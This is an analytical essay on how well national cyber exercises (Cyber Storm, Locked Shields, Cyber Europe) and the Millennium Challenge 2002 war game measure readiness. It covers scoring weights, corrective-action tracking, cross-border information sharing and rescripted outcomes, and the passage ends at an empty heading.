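The 2024 report contains one clear disagreement. CISA and other agencies rated the simulated attack "High" on the national severity scale, while an interagency group that meets under the National Security Council thought its size warranted "Severe". Some important agencies had not contributed to the rating because they lacked the resources. The disagreement is useful evidence because it shows officials judging the same event differently, and CISA could easily test again whether agencies agree on a rating.

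Neither report goes through earlier recommendations and says whether anyone carried them out. CISA mentions some progress, but a reader has to compare the reports to find out what happened to the national plan. None of the 39 recommendations from 2024 has a deadline, and 12 are addressed to "the federal government" as a whole. They fall short of FEMA's model of a specific, time-bound corrective action, although CISA or the participants may have set owners and dates privately.

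CISA could fill some of these gaps in its report on Cyber Storm X. The agency announced that the exercise would take place in autumn 2026 with 2,000 participants, up from 500 in the first edition (reprinted by HSToday as *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that it has been held. The announcement lists "AI risks" among current threats but does not describe the scenario, so it is unclear whether players will face an AI-enabled attack. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends Cyber Storm as preparation for such an attack. CISA has also rehearsed AI incidents separately, SecurityWeek reported.

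In the announcement, CISA also claims that the series has made the national response more resilient. Its evidence is a few comments from past participants, one of whom said the exercise had improved their agency's posture "tenfold". The comments show that people valued the exercise, but CISA does not explain what improved tenfold.

### How the United States tracks corrective actions

The public learns even less from the National Level Exercises, which FEMA runs for the whole of government. Their results are not public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). A Senate report found federal agencies largely unprepared for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, although they had been holding national exercises on terrorist attacks since 2000. In 2006 Congress required FEMA to test the country's readiness for catastrophes at least every two years.

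These exercises alternate between natural disasters and hostile attacks. The 2020 edition was to focus on cybersecurity, but FEMA cancelled most of it to deal with COVID-19. The next two simulated an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest and a hurricane in Hawaii, and the second also included cyberattacks on Guam. The current edition began in April 2026 and is due to finish in 2027. Its participants, who include Colorado and the trade association for investor-owned electricity companies, are rehearsing the response to cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. If FEMA follows its usual practice, it will not publish how they performed.

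Even if the results stay private, someone has to make sure agencies fix the problems. In May 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that FEMA had no formal way to track best practices, lessons and corrective actions at its headquarters. The Congressional Research Service cites this finding when discussing National Level Exercises, but GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) was about reviews of real disasters. FEMA had completed reviews for 29 percent of the disasters since January 2017. Reviews for another 43 percent were pending or in progress, and FEMA had not done the rest or did not know their status.

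Headquarters kept its lessons in a series of Excel files. FEMA had adopted a Defense Department system for this after an earlier GAO recommendation, but had stopped using it by July 2019, partly because staff found it hard to use. Regional officials also told GAO that they generally could not see what happened to a problem after they passed it up to headquarters.

FEMA launched a replacement, the Issue Resolution System, in June 2022, and GAO has since marked its recommendation as implemented, though it wrote only that the system should let staff follow problems through to a solution "if fully utilized". FEMA officials described the system as the place to record observations from major declared disasters. GAO does not mention exercises in its account, so it is unclear whether findings from National Level Exercises go into the system.

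Cyber Storm is run by a different agency from FEMA, and the Congressional Research Service warns that lessons from other departments' national exercises may never be combined with FEMA's. In July 2026 it suggested that Congress check whether agencies were using the findings. The Congressional Research Service (2024) had already described the same weakness in tracking, in almost the same words.

Even a complete list of closed actions would not show that the actions had worked. Kathy Hsu argued in FedScoop that closing a ticket proves that someone finished a task, and that finding out whether it helped requires repeating the test. For Cyber Storm, that would mean returning to the organisations that had no backup channel in 2024, cutting off their main channel again and checking whether they could still reach each other.

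## Locked Shields: what a scored live-fire competition measures

Unlike Cyber Storm, Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise with real break-ins, and its organisers score and rank the defenders. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), in Tallinn, has run it every year since 2010.

### How the exercise runs

The exercise is set in an invented war in which Crimsonia attacks its neighbour Berylia, an island country in the North Atlantic. Each blue team plays a rapid reaction team sent to help Berylia, and the red team attacks on Crimsonia's behalf. According to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in April 2026. They formed 16 multinational teams, most working from their own countries, and faced about 8,000 attacks in two days. They had to protect power grids, 5G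 networks, satellite systems, battle management systems and an election system, which the organisers added that year.

Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022), who helped to organise Locked Shields, describe its format in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*. Every team receives a network with the same layout, containing everything from office workstations to industrial equipment. Teams have one day to explore it, then face two days of attacks. Organisers maintain the network, run the storyline, grade written work and play ordinary users who complain when something stops working.

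The organisers test all of this a month before Locked Shields in a full rehearsal called the Partners' Run. In March 2026, 16 teams from universities, companies and defence organisations faced about 6,000 attacks. The University of Tartu (2026) reported that its joint team with the Estonian Defence League's cyber unit won for the second year in a row.

A joint team from Latvia and Singapore won the main event in April. A team from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland came second, and one from France and Sweden came third.

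### How teams gain and lose points

| Category | What counts | How the organisers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether services are running | Software checks them at short intervals |
| Usability | Whether people can use them | Staff playing users report faults, and the team loses points until it fixes them |
| Attacks | Break-ins through websites, networks and users' computers | The team loses points for each success |
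| Forensics | Traces of the attackers in evidence files | Software marks most answers |
| Reporting | Reports on the situation and on the attackers | Graders mark them from 0 to 12 |
| Legal and communications | Legal analysis, press work, social media and interviews | Graders mark them from 0 to 12 |

Technical tasks usually carry 65 to 75 percent of the scoring weight. Teams also practise national-level decision-making, but the 2024 results have no separate category for it.

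In 2022, as many points were at stake for keeping services running as for resisting attacks. This balance discourages teams from protecting their systems by switching them off. The red team usually leaves attacks on availability until the end, so most downtime comes from defenders who block too much. The availability score therefore largely measures whether a team can secure a system without breaking it, which is a valuable skill but different from coping with an enemy who tries to cut the power on the first morning.

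The scoring also leaves out some defences that matter in real life. When the red team needs a user to open a malicious file, the scenario has the user open it, so a country gets no credit for having taught its civil servants to be suspicious.

Organisers can also add or deduct points at their discretion. They may compensate a team for a fault in the exercise network, or penalise a team that sets up a dummy service to fool the automatic checks. These adjustments make the contest fairer, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much they affected a result.

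### How weights alone can reorder teams

Suppose three teams have the following marks out of 100, and the organisers are choosing between two sets of weights, both within the usual range.

| Team | Technical | Non-technical | Total at 75/25 | Total at 65/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 75.0 (first) | 73.0 (third) |
| B | 74 | 76 | 74.5 (second) | 74.7 (second) |
| C | 70 | 84 | 73.5 (third) | 74.9 (first) |

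The ranking reverses even though the teams' performance is the same. Neither set of weights is wrong, because the choice depends on the relative value of good legal advice and a working server.

Real results can be just as sensitive. Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, a master's thesis, gives the official 2024 scores of four of the 18 teams, under code letters. Team P won and Team J finished in the top three. Combining some of the categories gives these figures:

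| | Team P | Team J | Team H | Team F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability and usability | 26,834 | 25,386 | 23,319 | 25,488 |
| Attacks | −4,658 | −4,291 | −9,610 | −6,361 |
| Reporting | 13,989 | 16,267 | 13,782 | 14,714 |
| Forensics | 8,518 | 7,989 | 8,406 | 6,210 |
| Legal | 14,478 | 12,158 | 14,505 | 9,511 |
| Communications | 4,667 | 4,851 | 4,667 | 4,789 |
| System resets and discretionary points | −775 | +167 | 0 | −350 |
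| Published total | 63,053 | 62,527 | 55,069 | 54,003 |

Team P beat Team J by 526 points. If legal work had counted for a quarter less, Team J would have finished 54 points ahead. Discretionary points changed the gap by 592 points in Team J's favour, more than the final margin.

The comparison between H and F is a bigger problem for using the total as a measure of cyber defence. Team F did much better at keeping systems running and attackers out, with a net lead of 5,418 points in the first two rows. It still finished 1,066 points behind Team H, mainly because Team H did far better on legal tasks. On these figures, Team F would have been the better choice for keeping the power on.

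CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes a scoring system redesigned that year to reward collaboration and resilience, but gives neither the new weights nor a definition of either term. The aim is sensible, since countries under attack would need to help each other. Teams already had to work with their neighbours on shared infrastructure before the redesign. However, the more a team's points depend on other teams, the less they show about that team alone. Mäses and colleagues point out that closely connected tasks create a related problem, because a team that prevents a crisis has less chance to show how well it would have explained one to the public.

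### What a high rank shows about a country

LMT Group's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026) calls the win a strong signal of Latvia's growing stature in cyber defence. LMT, a telecommunications company, had seven specialists on the winning team and two more among the organisers. A CCDCOE representative told Janes that participants generally come from the armed forces, government and private companies (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026).

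Countries decide whom to send, which is the main reason not to read the ranking as a league table of national readiness. Members of two of the four teams in Tammsoo's study mentioned volunteers. A country with 200 excellent defenders could win even if most of its hospitals and town councils were badly protected. In a real national crisis, the seven people from LMT might have to stay at work and defend LMT. The rank is evidence of what a country's chosen defenders can do when they are all free at the same time. Team sizes also varied, from 118 to 285 members across the four teams.

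Joint teams make it hard to credit any one country. Singapore, France and Germany each belonged to a top-three team in both 2025 and 2026, with different partners each year. This hints at lasting strength in those countries, but chance alone would produce one or two such repeats. Sweden won with Iceland in 2023 and came third with France in 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector (2026), but the published rankings don't show how much each partner contributed.

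Teams also know the date long in advance. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, reports in *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) that the alliance's own team began working with the two countries in September 2025, seven months before play, and held workshops in three countries. Before the 2024 exercise, Team P held two large internal exercises, and Team J held weekly meetings and several full rehearsals. Both wrote detailed plans for the opening minutes. But the exercise is harder than real life in one respect, because most defenders know their own networks far better than anyone can know Berylia's after a day. Such a short introduction is realistic for a rapid reaction team but not for a power company's permanent staff.

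Giving every team the same systems makes the contest fair but removes many of the differences that would matter in a real attack. Teams do not have to defend the ageing computers in their own country's hospitals or find out whether its utilities keep usable backups.

Some of what teams learn is specific to Locked Shields. Team J reused automation scripts from previous years, some of which failed in rehearsal because the environment had changed. Team F assumed that the red team knew every flaw in its web applications, so fixing 19 out of 20 would be no better than fixing none. It isolated the applications instead. That was clever under the exercise's rules, but against a real attacker who knew of only a few flaws, fixing 19 would usually be well worth the effort. Team P said that the reporting expected in the exercise differed from that used in real operations.

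Low ranks are even harder to interpret. Teams F and H mainly wanted to teach newcomers, who made up 60 to 70 percent of Team H by one member's estimate. Of the four teams, Team H lost the most points to attacks. That might reflect inexperience, but a government that fills its team with beginners may strengthen its future defences more than one that sends the same experts every year.

### The organisers' case for cooperation

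CCDCOE does not claim that the ranking measures national readiness. Mart Noorma, its director in 2025, said the true strength of Locked Shields lies in cooperation, although the exercise is competitive. Slawomir Roginski, who led NATO's team in 2026, said it had developed from a small technical competition into a cooperative model in which nations exchange experience.

Competition is hard to remove from Locked Shields. In 2021 the organisers focused on individual feedback and did not share the overall rankings, but most teams posted their totals in a common chat, so anyone could work out the order. In 2026, SecurityWeek listed the top three in no particular order, but LMT published the ranking within a week of the exercise ending. Competition probably helps training, because people prepare harder for a contest they want to win.

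A 2022 survey provides reasonable evidence that participants value the exercise, since 93 percent of respondents said they would recommend it to colleagues. But only about 10 percent of blue team members replied, and satisfied people may have been more likely to do so. Thirteen percent of respondents commented on the scoring, and their most common complaint was that it was unclear. One wrote that the event was meant to be training and not a game. The organisers have a reason to keep some rules vague, because teams can more easily exploit rules they know, but an unexplained score is difficult to learn from.

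Mäses and colleagues could not test teams before and after the exercise, so their study cannot show how much anyone's skills improved. Some of the lessons teams took home still sound useful outside the game. A member of Team P concluded that specialists who hunt for intruders produce little more than a long list of threats unless there are enough ordinary IT staff to fix the problems. A government could act on that lesson without knowing where its team ranked. The exercise plausibly improves cooperation between countries too, but CCDCOE's announcements about the 2025 and 2026 exercises give no example of a real attack in which contacts from Locked Shields helped.

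### Experiments with AI

In 2024, a defender on Team P used a large language model to write quick replies to the simulated users. CCDCOE introduced "AI-driven narratives" into the 2025 exercise, and said in 2026 that its partners had helped integrate AI across key components. CCDCOE did not explain how either use of AI worked or whether it made the exercise harder.

The most detailed public work concerns AI for defenders. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from CCDCOE and several defence and academic institutions, uses Locked Shields as its case study. Researchers published designs for fully automated blue teams in 2021, and the paper reviews what language models could add. Its proposals include having models answer support tickets, search logs and network traffic for signs of attack, find and correct faulty settings, and write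 reports that people can read.

Mauno Pihelgas, one of its authors, belongs to a joint AI research team that has tried such ideas in the exercise. Pihelgas (2026) describes exploring how AI agents could sort large numbers of alerts, add information about the affected systems and identify the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and the agent on each machine discovered it separately, at a slightly different stage. If the agents had shared what they knew, the first to find the vulnerability could have warned the rest. Pihelgas therefore expects specialised agents that work together to be more useful than a single general assistant.

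This is a practical lesson about designing automated defences, but it does not show how well they work. The account, published on the website of the software company Dynatrace, includes no accuracy rate, false-alarm count or comparison with human defenders.

After the 2026 exercise, the CCDCOE representative told Janes that language models with few restrictions were a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. The representative added that these models had not existed in their current form a year earlier. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that CCDCOE had since brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, its offensive operations exercise.

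Ordinary Locked Shields scores are a poor test of the claim about both sides. If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, scores could stay the same while both become far more capable. If only some teams have good AI tools, their rank will partly reflect the tools. But the exercise is unusually well suited to an experiment, because its teams defend identical networks against the same red team. The organisers could give the same AI tools to eight of the 16 teams, chosen at random, and compare how quickly each group found intruders. With eight teams in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference, but a "massive" one ought to be visible.

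## Cyber Europe: coordination across borders

Cyber Europe tests whether authorities in one country would warn those in another about an attack and whether they could agree on a response, while Locked Shields tests how well a team defends a network. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has run Cyber Europe since 2010, usually every two years. Players mostly work from their own offices, as in Cyber Storm, while a control team in Athens sends them injects.

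National governments are responsible for their own security, and ENISA cannot give them orders. Coordination therefore depends on governments voluntarily sharing information, including information they might prefer to keep private.

### Three levels of coordination

If ransomware closed ports in five countries, national incident response teams (CSIRTs) would respond at the technical level by comparing samples of the malware and working out how to stop it. They cooperate through the CSIRTs Network, which an EU directive set up in 2016.

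At the operational level, senior staff from national cybersecurity authorities work out how many ports are closed, how long repairs will take and what help is available. Their network, EU-CyCLONe, began in 2020 and connects the technicians with the politicians. At the political level, ministers decide, for example, whether to publicly blame a foreign government. They can make these decisions through the Council of the EU's own crisis arrangements.

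Cyber Europe has mostly tested the first two levels:

| Edition | Invented target | People taking part | Levels tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Internet links between countries | About 80 players from 22 countries | Not separated |
| October 2012 | Online government and banking services | 571 players from 25 countries | Not separated |
| April 2014 to February 2015 | Energy | 657 in the technical phase, over 840 in the operational phase, 58 in the strategic phase | Each in its own phase |
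| October 2016 | Digital industry | 948 registered | Technical and operational |
| June 2018 | Aviation | 892 registered | Mainly technical |
| June 2022 | Healthcare | 918 registered | Technical and operational |
| June 2024 | Energy | About 5,000 | Technical and operational |
| June 2026 | Rail and shipping | Over 5,000 | All three, according to ENISA |

Of the editions before 2026, the 2014 one came closest to testing political leaders, but the 58 people in its strategic phase were senior officials responsible for cybersecurity, not ministers. Smaller exercises are also for officials. BlueOLEx, which began in 2019, brings together the heads of national cybersecurity authorities, and CySOPEx lets EU-CyCLONe's staff practise its procedures. ENISA generally publishes short announcements about these events, which give outsiders little evidence of how well the officials performed.

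The apparent growth of Cyber Europe since 2022 may partly reflect a change in counting. ENISA noted in earlier years that several people often shared one registered account, so its totals were too low. Counts for 2026 also differ. The Swiss national cybersecurity centre reported around 1,000 participants in *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026), while Romania's cybersecurity directorate reported just over 950, according to AGERPRES's *Over 950 cybersecurity experts participate in Cyber Europe 2026 international exercise*.

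### What happened when players tried to reach each other

ENISA published much more about the first exercise than about most later ones. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2010* (2011) describes how the organisers cut the fictional internet links between countries one after another. Players spent the first hour using existing directories and search engines to look for their counterparts abroad, then the organisers gave them a contact book. After the exercise, 55 percent of the countries were not at all confident that they could quickly find the right organisation in a real crisis.

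The most common difficulties were language problems and busy phone lines. Contact was also very uneven, with one country recording 80 phone calls and another only four. Some information was never shared because groups such as police and intelligence services had different ways of handling classified material.

It was often unclear which country or agency was leading, though ENISA did not report an open dispute over who should. Countries declared a crisis at different times because they defined its seriousness differently, and they were evenly divided on whether each should have a single point of contact. In one case, a country's agencies decided to leave an internet provider to repair a broken link and asked agencies in a neighbouring country to do the same, although no internet providers were taking part in the exercise. That decision might be sensible in real life.

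Companies joined the exercise in 2012, and by then the authorities had standard operating procedures. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2012* (2012) found that the procedures gave the response some structure but were hard to scale up to the number of countries involved. A fast response depended on players already knowing them. Within some countries, overlapping public and private procedures made cooperation harder.

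In 2024, fourteen years after the first Cyber Europe exercise, alerts still did not reliably reach other affected countries. ENISA's after-action report on that year's exercise describes a simulated incident at a gas storage site that affected two member states. Energy companies had no trouble reporting incidents to their own national authorities. But under the rules then in force, the neighbouring country would hear about an incident only if the authority that received the report considered the incident's effects abroad. Observers found no clear evidence that authorities asked about these effects. Some teams named other affected countries, but it was unclear how they had identified them.

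Electricity companies had a procedure for judging cross-border effects, but the gas sector had no procedure for activating measures in a cross-border incident. Cybersecurity authorities also struggled to assess how the attacks would affect energy supplies. A response team that understands the malware may still not know that a neighbouring country is about to run short of gas.

### Which problems came back

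Missing or unfamiliar procedures appear in most of the public reports, but the problem has changed over time:

- In 2010, there were no European procedures for handling cyber incidents.
- In 2014, according to Gavrila, Ogée and colleagues (2015), in *ENISA CE2014 After Action Report*, procedures helped, but players would have responded faster had they known them better.
- In 2016, the procedures still lacked official endorsement, and there was no EU framework for cooperating in a cyber crisis. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2016* (2017) acknowledged that previous exercises had also highlighted this.
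- In 2018, ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2018* (2018) called technical cooperation "mature and effective", but the EU still had to define and test the procedures for its first crisis plan, the 2017 Blueprint.
- In 2022, EU-CyCLONe's procedures were still drafts that needed attention, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2022*.

The Cyber Europe findings suggest slow progress rather than simple repetition. Technicians got working procedures first, and gaps then appeared at the operational level and in particular industries. The exercises may have helped, although new EU laws were also pushing states in the same direction.

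The link between levels has been a more persistent problem. In 2012 some countries struggled with decisions that belonged at a higher level. In 2016 players sometimes failed to connect their technical work to a strategy for ending the crisis, and in 2018 ENISA wrote that it was not obvious how the levels would interact in real life. One objective of the 2022 exercise addressed this problem, but *Cyber Europe 2022* (Christoforatos, Lella and colleagues, 2022) states only that the goals were "mainly achieved", and the detailed findings went to the planners.

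Withholding results makes other trends hard to follow too. Later public reports do not mention language problems. Countries may have solved them, or the findings may have stayed private. ENISA produced three versions of its 2016 report. National response teams and exercise planners received the full report, other participants received a version without the findings on EU-level cooperation, and the public received one chapter.

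ENISA's public statements have also been more confident than its reports. During the 2014 exercise, IT Europa quoted the agency's director, Udo Helmbrecht, as saying that Europe now had procedures to mitigate a cyber crisis collectively, but two years later nobody had officially endorsed them. ENISA wrote in *EU improves its capacity to tackle cyber crises*, its announcement of the 2018 results, that the exercise had proved the EU well equipped to respond. In the report itself, ENISA made that judgement only about the technical level.

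It is also unclear who will fix the failure to report gas incidents across borders. The 2024 report lists eight lessons with owners and deadlines, which is better than Cyber Storm's public record, but all eight are about running the exercise, such as giving players more feedback. The reporting failure has no owner or deadline. ENISA explains that it can usually only offer guidance, and that improvements are up to the organisations, industries and states concerned.

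### WannaCry, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Gavrila and colleagues conceded in 2015 that real-time sharing among many countries had never happened in real life. The first real test came on 12 May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware began spreading by itself between computers. Europol estimated that it hit more than 200,000 victims, including British hospitals, in at least 150 countries. ENISA announced that it and the member states were using the standard procedures from Cyber Europe, and called this the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level.

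States therefore used a channel they had rehearsed. Response teams from 24 countries had practised the same procedures in June 2016 in a smaller exercise called EuroSOPex. The use of the channel is the best evidence that Cyber Europe's training carried over to a real crisis, but it does not show that the channel reduced the damage. A security researcher slowed the outbreak within hours by registering a web address that switched the malware off, and Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

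NotPetya was a harder case because it did its damage quickly and the best early evidence was in Ukraine, outside the EU's network. On 27 June 2017, this destructive malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software into the networks of multinational companies, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. After both the 2014 and 2016 exercises, ENISA had reported with satisfaction that players understood all aspects of the crisis within a few hours, but NotPetya could cripple a company in less time than that.

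The political response was far slower. The EU did not sanction a unit of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya until July 2020. Blaming a state requires evidence that governments may be reluctant to share with each other, and agreement among countries with different relations with Russia. An eight-hour strategic phase, like the one in the 2014 edition, can reproduce very little of this process.

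ENISA published its report on the 2016 exercise on 30 June 2017, three days after NotPetya struck. The public version doesn't mention NotPetya or WannaCry, and neither does the public report on the 2018 exercise. Comparing how the players behaved with how the same authorities had just responded to the real attacks would have been more informative than another satisfaction survey.

On 19 July 2024, a month after that year's Cyber Europe exercise, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes and published repair instructions, but staff had to fix many machines by hand. There was no attacker to identify, and no government had much to hide. Little is public about what authorities told each other, but even perfect communication between them would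 not have removed the need for manual repairs.

### The 2025 crisis plan and its first test

The EU adopted a revised Blueprint in June 2025. It sets out who should do what at the technical, operational and political levels, and calls for a rolling programme of exercises to test these arrangements. It is a recommendation, so it cannot require states to take part, share information or publish their results.

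Cyber Europe 2026, held on 10 and 11 June, was the first EU-wide test of the plan, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). In the scenario, attackers halted cargo in ports, caused near-collisions at sea and stopped cross-border trains, while ransomware hit ticketing services. Nothing in the scenario summary in ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) involves AI. Participants came from the EU, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and this wider participation would be valuable if another attack spread the way NotPetya did.

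According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the exercise also included the first operational test of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that can help countries under attack. ENISA expected players to follow its procedure for requesting this help. This part of the exercise can show whether officials understand the procedure, but not whether the companies would have enough staff if ten countries asked at once.

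Organisers and participants describe the purpose of the exercise slightly differently. ENISA's stated goal was to enhance preparedness. Spain's Defence Staff, in *The Joint Cyberspace Command successfully concludes its participation in 'Cyber Europe 2026'* (2026), said the primary objective was to assess the resilience of Europe's critical infrastructure. Simulated attacks on ports can't show how well the real ports would withstand an attack, so the exercise is much better suited to ENISA's goal.

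ENISA said in June that after-action reports would follow. The most useful figure they could contain is how long it took ministers in one country to learn of a problem noticed in another.

### Would states share facts that could hurt them?

In the 2010 exercise, each country received only a fragment of the map of Europe's internet links. Players realised they had to pool their fragments, and they drew the full map themselves. This was clever and cooperative, but no country lost anything by sharing its fragment.

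In a real crisis, a country may need to tell its neighbours that a ministry ignored a warning, that a bank cannot pay its customers or that an intelligence service has access to the attackers' computers. Disclosing such facts could bring down a minister, start a bank run or lose an intelligence source. The indicators for the 2016 and 2018 exercises included the number of meetings and teleconferences and how timely and useful the information was, but not whether anyone had disclosed something against their own interests.

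Cooperation is weak evidence of readiness when states lose nothing by it, just like a pass in a very easy exercise. States that would hide a damaging fact in a real crisis would probably still share an invented one in an exercise, so we learn very little from seeing them do it.

An exercise is therefore more informative when participants don't share information than when they do. In 2024, observers found no evidence that energy companies exchanged information with their peers in other countries. The companies may have been too busy, or observers may have missed some exchanges, but fear of real losses is unlikely to be the reason, because the incidents were imaginary.

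The best counterargument is that exercises build trust, and people tell more to those they trust. Ninety-five percent of the countries in the 2010 exercise thought it had built trust, and during WannaCry, response teams used a shared channel when they all faced the same malware. But the technician who trusts a colleague abroad is often not the person who can authorise sharing sensitive information. That decision may belong to a minister, a company's lawyers or an intelligence service, who may never have met anyone from the other country.

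Organisers could test this part of the process by giving each country a private, embarrassing fact that its neighbours need and timing how long it takes the neighbours to receive it. The officials who would have to approve its release in a real crisis would need to take part. The players would still know that nothing was at stake, but if approval took two days in an exercise, it would be unwise to expect it within an hour in a crisis.

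## Millennium Challenge 2002: rescripting and the wish to avoid visible failure

The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, were publicly testing their own ideas, so they had much more at stake than the countries in Cyber Europe, which lost nothing by sharing invented facts. Within days, the opposing side sank much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers put most of the ships back in play and later took over the opposing side's decisions, and the American side won.

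### Purpose, size and cost

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on the orders of Congress. The exercise cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. The command counted 25 locations in its final report, but its commander, General William "Buck" Kernan, said there were 26 in the press briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), with 17 for simulation and nine for live forces.

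*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. It describes a Blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and a Red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general. Red played the forces of a rogue general in a country resembling Iran or Iraq in 2007. Much of the fighting took place in linked computer models, but real troops also had to carry out landings at set times.

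The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that US forces could win quickly if they understood an enemy well enough to choose each action for its effect. Blue therefore had a new intelligence method called operational net assessment, which treated the enemy as a system with political, economic, social and military parts. Blue was also supposed to combine force with diplomacy and other pressure, an approach called effects-based operations.

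Before the exercise, Kernan said it would be free play and Red could win. Van Riper had reason to want that promise, because in the previous year's exercise the control team had ruled that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the earlier exercise had supported its concepts.

### The attack and the refloated ships

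Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights, which left Blue little to intercept. Red then fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. By Van Riper's account, the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

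Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, as does Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The Irish Times' 2002 article *When 'Saddam' won the war* gives 16. Both figures include an aircraft carrier. But the control team ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) wrote that the organisers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. He dated the report 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. The National Security Archive (2024) recounts that the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for the report, and then released only part of it.

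Kernan had a practical reason for bringing the ships back. Troops were waiting to carry out real landings, and the air force could spare its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. According to Jones, 20 percent of the participants were in live training, which would be about 2,700 people. Stopping the exercise would have wasted their time.

OODA Loop reported that Van Riper had played in many such games and expected a reset after the first attack. He complained mainly about what happened next.

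### How the organisers took over the enemy

The organisers had already barred Red from beginning a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because they lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock. They changed the night rules twice in the first week, and under the final version Blue could start a ground battle at night but Red could not.

On 29 July, the exercise director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff without going through Van Riper. The chief of staff worked full-time for the command, and the director was his boss, according to an Army Times story excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). The control team told Red to switch on its air defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. If any survived, the team would turn them off. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

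The organisers also refused to let Red use chemical weapons, and gave different reasons at different times. The director first said that it would be out of character for the general Van Riper was playing. Three days later, the organisers said that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. In September, Kernan said that the landing troops could not have waited for the chemicals to clear. This last reason is the most convincing because it follows from the 36-hour limit on the aircraft.

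By August, the organisers were scripting the results. When Blue could not assemble enough strength to capture four islands, the organisers had the defenders of two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find Red's commander, so the organisers gave Blue his location every day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

### Which reading does the evidence support?

Van Riper said that the command had scripted the exercise to confirm its concepts. The evidence for scripting is conclusive. Kernan told reporters in September 2002 that nobody had preconceived anything, but the command later wrote in its 752-page final report that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". It did not release the report publicly for about ten years. Because the ending was fixed, even an unready force would have won, so Blue's victory is not evidence of readiness.

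The evidence about motive is mixed. Zenko reports that officials told the press all 11 major concepts had been validated. But Kernan said at his September briefing that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work. This admission makes it unlikely that the command was determined to approve everything.

Kernan was also right that the simulation had flaws. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match. Ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon were suddenly within sight of the shore, and Red attacked at about that time. The organisers had also switched off the models of the ships' self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

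Van Riper's report includes a partial check on how much such flaws mattered. A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage from Red's attack. When a later examination of the models showed that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. However, he did not correct for the fleet being closer to shore than normal. Neither side seems to have published a rerun with the ships in their normal positions, so we cannot know how many would have survived.

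The flaws do not explain why the attack surprised Blue's staff. The day before the ultimatum expired, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's concept development, said he had seen the attack coming but Blue's staff, relying on operational net assessment, had not. He said the method "obviously" failed. That failure was probably the exercise's most valuable finding, and it would be valid even if Blue had lost no ships.

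Kernan also said that Van Riper had judged Millennium Challenge as an exercise when it was primarily an experiment. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) noted that the Defense Department had called it both, often in the same paragraph. But the distinction hurts Kernan's case, because helping one side win can be reasonable in a training exercise, while an experiment is supposed to show whether an idea works. Cash himself said that as an experimenter he wanted a concept to fail and worked hard to make it fail.

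### The war with Iran in 2026

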